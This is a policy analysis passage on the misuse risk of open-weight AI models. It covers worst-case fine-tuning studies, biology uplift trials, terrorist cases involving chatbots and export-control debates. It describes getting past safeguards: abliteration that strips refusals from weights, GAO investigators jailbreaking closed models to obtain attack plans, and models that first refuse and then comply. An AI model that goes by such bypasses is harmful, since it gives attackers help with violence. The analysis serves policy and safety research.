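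### OpenAI tests its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed the attacker had expertise and more than a million dollars for computing, and they used OpenAI's best methods to build the most harmful versions they could. OpenAI has kept those versions private.

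The worst-case model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model. It was well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers judged the worst-case model below the "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but would not advance it much.

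OpenAI's gpt-oss study is the most direct study of open weights so far, and the paper is open about its limits. OpenAI did not also try to make rival open models as harmful as possible, so it probably overstated what gpt-oss added. However, it relied on test scores and did not observe people trying to do something with the model. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, although a company that only wanted reassurance would have had little need to build the most harmful version it could.

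Wallace's group also examined keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, a defence that users cannot simply switch off. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved some of the biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues cite experiments by other teams in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They suggest that filtering works better when developers remove a whole field of knowledge than when they remove a narrow topic. Removing a whole field also makes the model less useful to honest biologists.

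### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 tested beginners on a larger scale and reached very different results. In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology tried to solve difficult problems at a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading chatbots. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate, and the true figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9.

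On four of the tests, the researchers could also compare the beginners with experts who had no AI. The beginners with chatbots did better on three of them, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes this result less striking. The chatbots often scored higher alone than when beginners used them. Some beginners evidently ignored good answers or failed to ask for them, so more practice might have helped them.

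The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, using a harmless substitute. The researchers randomly assigned them to have either the internet alone or the internet and the newest chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had the chatbots.

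Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) finished the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This is no evidence of a benefit, but too few people finished to rule one out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with chatbots and 19 percent without. Because the tasks turned out to be much harder, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a benefit even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success.

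The partial results favoured the chatbots, whose users got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Among chatbot users, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the others. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to about 9 percent. The plausible range was wide, from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

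The participants' opinions were consistent with chatbots giving a modest benefit. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with chatbots came to think the chatbots were helping less, while people without them came to think they were missing out on more. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful source, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The contrast between the two studies partly supports the sceptics about Aum. Chatbots helped a great deal with finding and applying knowledge, and much less with hands-on work. But more than half the people who had only the internet kept cells alive, a skill that experts had expected to be difficult to learn without a teacher. Some of the practical barriers may therefore be lower than the sceptics assume, with or without AI.

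The laboratory trial also left out several obstacles that a terrorist would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. This made success easier than it would be in real life, and meant the trial could not show whether a chatbot helps people get past these obstacles.

### Which attacker, and compared with what

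In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's paper at Tsinghua University, James Zhang (2026) argues that safety tests often don't define the attacker. He proposes that researchers state in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. His point applies to the biological studies, whose hypothetical attackers differed greatly.

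| Study | Stand-in for the attacker | Comparison | Bearing on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 people with mixed knowledge, for up to three hours | An open model with and without its safeguards | Shows what removing the safeguards changes, but not whether the model adds anything to the internet |
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams of three with mixed skills, for seven weeks | A chatbot and the internet against the internet alone | Indirect |
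| Virology test of 2025 | None; the model answered alone | A closed model against specialists | Indirect |
| Wallace and colleagues | An expert with a large computing budget, but nobody used the model for a biological task | A modified open model against o3 and other open models | Direct, but based on test scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners at a computer | Chatbots and the internet against the internet alone | Indirect |
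| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners in an equipped laboratory | Chatbots and the internet against the internet alone | Indirect, though the chatbots ran without their safety filters |

Only Gopal's and Wallace's groups tested open-weight models. The other groups tested whether a chatbot is more useful than a search engine, which matters just as much for closed models. Neither study of open weights had a comparison group using only the internet, so neither measured how much an open model adds to what a person could already do.

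Hong's trial is still informative about open models, because a chatbot without filters is close to what the user of an open model would have. The contrast with closed models is weaker, however, because about 90 percent of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the chatbots despite the safeguards. If a terrorist can get the same help from a closed model, keeping the weights closed prevents little, and e in the formula is low. The potential benefit of restricting open weights therefore depends on how well closed models are protected, and it has risen since the study because companies have strengthened their safeguards.

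A more important gap is that nobody in these studies resembled Aum. RAND gave some teams the role of a cult, but they only wrote plans. The people who worked in a laboratory were beginners with eight weeks, not trained scientists with years to work and a chatbot to consult whenever something failed. Bengio and colleagues say researchers still disagree about whether AI helps beginners most or makes existing experts more efficient. The evidence so far suggests that AI gives beginners a modest gain in practical work, but there is much less evidence about the kind of group that has come closest to using such a weapon.

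### Better models and a shorter lag

The laboratory trial tested models that are now well over a year old. Hong's group warned against using the result to estimate the worst that the newest models could do. RAND's 2024 result also went out of date, since 2025 models could do things that 2023 chatbots could not.

There are more specific reasons to expect larger effects. The beginners in the laboratory struggled most where the chatbots made mistakes about genetic sequences and materials, and newer systems built for biology make fewer such mistakes. People are also becoming better at using chatbots. About 40 percent of the chatbot users in the trial never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret pictures.

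These reasons do not prove that the effect has grown much. The chatbots in Hong's trial included o3, which had outscored 94 percent of the specialists on a written test, yet almost everyone using them failed. Further gains in test scores could be just as slow to improve results in the lab, and a new trial would be needed to find out.

Companies that test newer models have become less sure that those models are safe. James Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This was a more serious concern than help for beginners, since a state programme already has scientists and laboratories. But being unable to rule out a risk is different from having evidence of it. Anthropic also warned that ruling out such risks with existing tests might soon be difficult or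 impossible, so companies could become unable to do so for many models, including some harmless ones.

The abilities of closed models matter for open ones because open models catch up. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). By early 2026, Bengio's group put the gap at less than a year, and Casper's at 6 to 12 months. If that holds for biology, open models about as capable as the chatbots in the laboratory trial should have existed by the summer of 2026, and open models comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 should appear by about February 2027.

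The estimate is rough because it comes mainly from general tests of ability, and an open developer that filters its training data could fall further behind in biology than in mathematics. It is still useful for planning. When a danger is found in a closed model, governments and open developers have up to a year to prepare for the same danger in an open model, which nobody can recall.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI and the safety group Concordia AI say that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because open weights can't be withdrawn once released. They also think that misuse of the largest models is mostly a risk from well-funded groups, since running and modifying such models takes expensive computers and expertise. That makes a group like Aum a more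 plausible threat than a lone terrorist. However, one skilled person can modify a model and share the result with thousands of others. Smaller models are also improving, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even these could reach the "High" level if progress continues.

### Many small additions

Comparing each new model with the last one can hide a growing danger, because many releases that each add an acceptably small risk can add up to a large one. Wallace's group raised this problem in its own study, and Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning.

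Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that each new open model raises the current chance by 10 percent. The first release adds 10 expected deaths a year. After ten releases, the chance is about 2.6 times the original. After twenty, it is about 6.7 times the original, or roughly 670 expected deaths a year, even though each release raised it by only 10 percent.

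The twentieth developer could truthfully say that a terrorist who lacked its model would use the nineteenth, which is nearly as good. In the formula, s is close to one for every release because the previous release is always available as a substitute. The argument is correct for a single release, since withholding the twentieth model alone would prevent only about 61 of the 670 deaths. But each of the earlier developers could have used the same argument, and together their releases would have raised expected deaths by about 570 a year.

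OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing open models, found that it added little, and released it. The next developer can now include gpt-oss in that comparison. Wallace's group recommended that developers also assess the total risk, so that they notice when a series of small increases reaches a dangerous level.

The opposite mistake is to blame one release for the whole accumulated risk. If 19 similar models are already in circulation, blocking the twentieth does not remove them. A rule could do much more if it also blocked later models, and more still if it covered developers in every country. Comparing a model with the previous one is therefore right for a company deciding on a single release, but not for a government setting policy for all releases.

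To measure the total increase in risk, researchers need a fixed baseline. They could give each generation of open models the tasks from Hong's trial and compare the results with those of the 76 people who had only the internet in 2025. Without these comparisons, a developer can show that its model is barely more dangerous than the last one even though nobody knows how dangerous the last one was.

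## How terrorists and extremists have used AI so far

Most of what is publicly known about how attackers have used AI concerns propaganda, guns and ordinary explosives rather than disease. Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorists online, keeps a list of cases in which an AI tool acted as an operational assistant. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to the group's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). The list covers terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence, so it can include killers who had no political cause.

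### Propaganda, translation and recruitment

In 2024 supporters of the Islamic State circulated news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters. *Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of the group's Afghan branch, has encouraged readers to use AI tools. Extremists also use AI to translate and transcribe older material. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses, because AI makes customised text, images, video and translations cheap to produce. It predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

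People can rarely tell from a finished video or leaflet which model made it, so nobody knows how much of this material came from open-weight models. AI should be compared with the volunteers, editing software and translation websites it replaces, rather than with a search engine. The Islamic State made polished films and drew tens of thousands of foreigners to Syria and Iraq before generative AI existed. AI probably adds little for an organisation like that, but it adds more for a lone sympathiser who has no designer and speaks one language.

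Researchers have not yet shown that AI propaganda recruits more people than the older kind. It may put some people off, since jihadists attach great importance to religious authority, which a chatbot does not have. In a Hudson Institute essay on the Islamic State's use of AI, Broekaert and Clarke reject both the talk of pandemonium and the hope that developers can perfect AI so that it is used only for good.

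The evidence on recruitment is even thinner. The best-known early case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. The chatbot ran on a commercial app and had no link to any terrorist group. It encouraged him, which a search engine would not have done, so comparisons between chatbots and search engines can miss an important difference.

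Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, emphasizes this kind of influence most. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), he argues that a chatbot can remove a hesitation or make someone feel that it takes his project seriously, and that many small nudges add up over a long exchange. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from a Singapore research institute, considers AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on their own and might one day run much of an outreach campaign. Investigators have not found such a campaign.

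### Planning attacks and making weapons

The first case to attract wide attention was the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. The driver, a serving special forces soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says logs showed he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on avoiding the police. The local sheriff called his use of ChatGPT a game-changer. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal acts. Livelsberger also had military training. The FBI treated the case as a suicide with no known terrorist connection.

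On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called it terrorism. Federal prosecutors said Bartkus had used an AI chat program, which they did not name, to research explosives. They also accused another man, Daniel Park, of sending him chemicals and staying at his house to experiment with him. The chatbot was probably easier to replace than the chemicals or Park's help.

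A more organised group was behind the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), citing Tech Against Terrorism, reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Indian police said several of the suspects were doctors. Doctors would have had less trouble than most people finding and understanding the same information elsewhere, but a group with several educated members and a shared purpose can also put good advice to use.

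In other cases, AI helped mostly with planning. ASIS International describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before he stabbed three female classmates in May 2025. A search engine could not have edited his manifesto, but a knife attack requires almost no technical knowledge. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The family of a critically wounded child is suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT allegedly gave the attacker. OpenAI has said it banned the attacker's account for violent content months earlier but did not tell the police at the time.

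At least one group has tried to build something more advanced. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model.

| Case | AI tool | Open weights? | What the user wanted from it | Would a search engine have done as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | No | Guidance on explosives and on avoiding police | Probably |
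| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Unnamed chat program | Unknown | Information about explosives | Probably, especially with a partner |
| Finland, May 2025 | Unnamed chatbot | Unknown | Help with a manifesto and a plan | Not for the writing, but the attack needed little knowledge |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | No | Research on bomb-making | Perhaps, for an educated group |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | ChatGPT | No | In dispute in court | Unclear until the court has seen the chats |
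| Yemen, disclosed September 2026 | Claude | No | Help with building missiles | The attempt failed even with the model |

Every AI tool identified in these cases was a closed model from a large American company. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that AI is starting to provide that ability. None of these cases clearly involved an attacker who needed AI to carry out the attack. AI may well have helped some attackers prepare faster or make fewer mistakes, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

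The cases support the argument in a Breaking Defense opinion article (2026) that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The article also warns that a major attack involving AI could lead to heavy-handed rules, including limits on distributing models. If the attacker had used a closed chatbot, such limits would repeat France's mistake in 2015, when officials considered blocking Tor after attackers had used phones and Telegram.

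### The Tech Against Terrorism tests

Because real cases are few and hard to interpret, several organisations have tested how chatbots respond to requests a terrorist might make. Tech Against Terrorism ran a pilot in July 2026 and a much larger test that October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that the October test put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. Some requests began by plainly stating that the sender was a terrorist who meant to cause mass harm. Three in five models failed, meaning that they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave a complete and specific answer to at least one request on a mass-casualty subject.

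Under the one-answer rule, a model fails if it fully answers even one dangerous request, so its chance of failing rises with the number of requests in the test. A model that fully answers one in 200 such requests would have a 22 percent chance of failing a test with 50 of them and a 78 percent chance of failing one with 300. The rule is reasonable when a terrorist can keep asking until something works. But the three-in-five figure is the share of models that failed, not the share of dangerous requests that succeeded.

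The overall failure rate also depends on which models the testers included. Abliteration alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, and every abliterated model failed. If 40 of 130 models had been abliterated, for example, an overall failure rate of 60 percent would mean that only 42 percent of the other models had failed. Including more abliterated models would raise the overall rate even though the other models were no less safe.

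Comparing one model with and without its safeguards is more informative. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration removed its safeguards and about 3 afterwards. The modified version gave detailed answers on attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the original refused to give. This is good evidence that safeguards on open weights protect only against people who leave them in place. It is weaker evidence of how useful the answers were, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 with far less knowledge than the leading models of 2026.

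In the pilot, which offers the clearest comparison of open and closed models, Hadley's team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Anthropic's closed model Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Hadley concluded that "open against closed is not the fault line". That is fair for models as their developers release them, though four closed models are a small sample. But two open models whose safeguards other people had removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, and people outside a company cannot remove a closed model's safeguards in the same way.

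The models complied with 17 percent of requests that included a harmful purpose and 42 percent of the same requests when they were presented as being for research. In 15 percent of all answers, the model refused at first and then supplied the content anyway. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, so a user who kept asking could probably have got more.

Unlike many tests, the pilot tried to account for search engines. The team ran equivalent web searches automatically to collect what a competent person would have found in a similar time, then graded the difference. About a third of answers went beyond the search results, and 15 of the 27 models gave at least one such answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This is a better design than counting refusals, but no person took part in the comparison. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners,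 models that did very well on written tests helped people only modestly with practical work.

Closed models also did badly in a government test. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, tried to get attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini using well-known ways of bypassing safeguards. ABC News reports that within 12 hours GAO investigators had obtained feasible plans for bombings or attacks on the electrical grid, and that they checked the instructions with a bomb squad commander, among other sources. They tested each platform only once, so the results show that such plans can be obtained but not how often the safeguards fail. The companies said they had since improved their safeguards.

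Tests of AI models' answers cannot show whether a terrorist would ask the question, believe the answer, have the money and skill to use it, or get caught. They also cannot show whether, without the model, he would have found the same information elsewhere or given up. Tech Against Terrorism also looked for real use, and found no evidence of extremist organisations using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026).

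Sceptics say terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning, but argues that an abliterated model on a private computer fits that description, and that no company can monitor or withdraw it. His argument is good but weakest on simplicity, because most people would find it easier to open ChatGPT on a phone than to choose, download and run a modified model. The known attackers mostly used whatever was popular.

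### Two forecasts about open models

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, began a project in August 2025 on how malicious non-state groups could get hold of AI. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025) set out the project's two stages, which were to map how such groups could gain access and then to judge whether existing arms control methods could be adapted. Arms control has mostly worked by restricting materials and equipment, which are much easier to control than a file. In November 2026, Lopez Conte wrote in the institute's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that the risk of open-source AI spreading to such groups was growing and that policy had not kept pace.

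The first half of that claim would be supported if police repeatedly found modified open models on the computers of arrested plotters, or if groups began exchanging their own versions. It would be weakened if police looked carefully for such models over several years and found only accounts with commercial chatbots. The number of modified models online is weaker evidence. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In late September, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 pages on the site advertising models without safeguards. Many of these models may be near-copies of one another, and most of the people who download them are probably curious rather than violent.

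In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

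Committing to predictions in advance improves on the warnings about encryption, because the people who made those warnings could usually find a case to fit them afterwards. But predictions about how an attack will happen can be tested only after one happens. A decade without an attack would not refute them, though it would give people less reason to care about them. There will also be only one first attack to test them against. If each prediction had an even chance of coming true for unrelated reasons, seven or more of the nine would still come true about 9 percent of the time.

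The broader argument is that specific mistakes make an attack more likely. An attack would support it if investigators showed that the attackers depended on a model that a developer had released, or a website had hosted, without precautions it could have taken. The argument would look weaker if the attackers had used AI only for things they could have done without it, or if no realistic precaution would have stopped them. The cases in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and New Delhi are not evidence for or against it, because the predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Failed attempts at such attacks could provide earlier, weaker evidence.

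### Use that leaves no record

Known cases understate how often attackers use open models. A company that runs a closed model can keep records of users' conversations, and police can ask for them. Anthropic could report on the users in Yemen because they were using its service. Someone who runs an open model at home leaves no such records with a provider.

Uneven detection could make open models look much rarer among plotters than they are. Suppose 40 plotters use commercial chatbots and 10 run open models themselves, and investigators detect AI use by 30 of the first group but only 2 of the second. Open models then account for 6 percent of the known cases but 20 percent of the real ones. Denning and Baugh's survey of encryption had the same weakness. Hadley adds that court cases reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so the record also lags behind as tools become better and easier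 to use.

Some cases are probably missing from the record, but the evidence that AI use can leave behind limits how many there could plausibly be. Police often seize computers after an attack, and may find a downloaded model or saved chats on them. People who pay a hosting company to run an open model leave an account behind. Careful plotters who escape notice are probably undercounted most, but those who carry out a major attack usually attract a very thorough investigation.

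Catastrophic attacks are rare, so the absence of one so far is also weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. Capable chatbots have been widely available for about four years, and even if they had doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 92 percent. Four years without one is strong evidence against a claim that AI would create a 50 percent chance of such an attack each year, since the chance of seeing none would then be only about 6 percent. Conventional attacks are far more common, so a large effect on them should be easier to detect.

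### Counting every mention of AI

An attacker who used a chatbot was not necessarily helped by it. If 60 percent of young adults use chatbots, about 60 percent of young attackers will have used one even if no chatbot ever made an attack easier. That share will rise as AI spreads, and police will get better at looking for AI use, so the count of attackers known to have used AI could rise even if AI causes no more harm.

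The 70 deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's list need the same care, since "linked to" was also the phrase that helped a money changer's turnover be mistaken for Hamas's income. If nine in ten of those people would have died anyway, AI contributed to seven deaths. If half would have, it contributed to 35. The list does not show which figure is closer, and either number of deaths would be worth trying to prevent. Some claims go well beyond these cases. The Algemeiner ran an article titled *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025), and in a March letter to the GAO, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) said AI "could fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape". The committee's warning may prove right, but the known cases do not show that such a change has happened.

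Investigators could reduce the uncertainty by comparing attackers who used AI with similar ones who did not, to see whether the first group prepared faster, chose deadlier methods or failed less often. They could also compare an attacker's chats with his search history, which would show whether he already knew the information the chatbot gave him. In November 2025 the House passed a bill, sponsored by August Pfluger of Texas, that would require the homeland security secretary to assess the threat from terrorist groups' use of generative AI each year. Those assessments would be more useful if they recorded which model each attacker used, whether he ran it himself, and what information it gave him that he had not already found.

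## The fight over releasing model weights, 2023 to 2026

Congress's first prominent complaint about published model weights mostly concerned ordinary crime. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anybody could download them. That June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the model's potential for misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms".

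The senators compared LLaMA with a closed model, which many later warnings did not do. ChatGPT had refused to write a note in which someone posed as a person's son and asked for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. The example shows what a closed model's safeguards can prevent. But a swindler can write that note himself in a few minutes, so LLaMA would add harm mainly by producing thousands of notes, each tailored to its victim. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

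### California's bill on catastrophic harm

By 2024 legislators were worrying about a much more dangerous user. That February, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. Its opening findings included a warning that AI might enable "the creation and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction". The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down and to take reasonable care not to cause or materially enable disasters such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.

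An early draft of the bill required developers to be able to shut down their models. Supporters of open models feared this would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have made. Legislators then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Meta and others still opposed the bill, partly because a court might hold a developer liable for what somebody else did with a modified version.

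SB 1047 also contained something close to a test of marginal risk, and few speeches for or against the bill treated the question as carefully. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer could have defended itself by showing that an attacker could have found the same information with a search engine.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". His objection is a fair criticism of the threshold, but it does not show that the warning about weapons was wrong. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

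### The Commerce Department's case for monitoring

Two months before the veto, federal officials had advised against restricting open weights for the time being. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report recommended that the government monitor such models and keep the option of acting later.

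The agency's main reason was a lack of evidence. Officials could not predict from existing models what later ones would do, and even if they had predicted this perfectly, the marginal risks and benefits would have been extremely difficult to measure. The agency also noted a problem with the order's definition, which covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Many capable open models were smaller, and better training methods kept letting small models match older, larger ones.

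NTIA proposed that the government watch for early warning signs, which it called "leading indicators". One was what the best closed models could do, since open models would probably match them within months or years. Commenters disagreed about the length of this lag. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open models, wrote that open developers had needed about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general figure.

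Monitoring was sensible advice in 2024, when RAND's experiment had found no significant help from chatbots in planning a biological attack. Monitoring works only if someone decides in advance which result would justify a restriction and can impose it before the developer publishes the model. If officials see the warning sign only after people have downloaded the model, it is too late to withhold it.

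### Chinese soldiers and American weights

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for processing intelligence and advising on operations. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in China. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was spending so heavily on its own AI. Within days it announced that American defence agencies could use Llama.

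Meta had an obvious interest in playing down ChatBIT, but it was probably right to. The researchers had trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount, and Chinese companies already published models they could have used instead of Llama. The report was good evidence that the Chinese military wanted to use open models, but it did little to show that Llama had given the military anything it lacked.

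In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and other Chinese developers followed. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models too, partly because such models might become global standards. By 2026 the worry in Washington had reversed, and the complaint was that American companies were building on Chinese weights.

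### The June 2026 directive

The most drastic American restriction of 2026 applied to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

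The rule was apparently motivated by fear of hackers who could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (get around its safeguards), but it covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than nine in ten people on Earth belong to that group, and hardly any of them are hackers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. If Anthropic had its facts right, the order prevented almost nothing because substitutes were available. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders could not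 check either side's account.

The government lifted the controls within three weeks. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers on bypassing the safeguards. The quick reversal fits Anthropic's view that the danger was small, though the two sides may also have reached a private understanding. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was transparent and grounded in technical facts.

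The directive could take effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Four days later the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2, so no official could have switched that model off.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it passed Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models that write the visible parts of websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Reports followed that some American officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. The administration also considered sanctions on Chinese developers over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

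The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. He thought they wrote it to prevent open models from being banned on safety grounds, a reasonable fear after what had happened to Fable 5. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, setting out the company's position.

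| What the signatories claimed | What Amodei replied | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies build on advanced models cheaply | He agreed | Nothing much in dispute |
| They increase competition | He agreed, at least for some uses | Prices and market shares |
| Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | He agreed | Nothing much in dispute |
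| Developers lose control of published weights, but prohibition is the wrong answer | He agreed, but wanted compulsory safety tests before release | Whether such tests predict misuse |
| Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use | He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more | How quickly defenders can fix what attackers can find |
| Outsiders can examine open models and improve their safeguards | He thought the opposite at least as likely | Whether anyone builds safeguards that users cannot remove |
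| Policymakers should not confuse ordinary distillation with theft, and should use targeted rules against unlawful copying | He agreed about targeted rules and wanted a crackdown on distillation at industrial scale | How much distillation shortens the gap between Chinese and American models |

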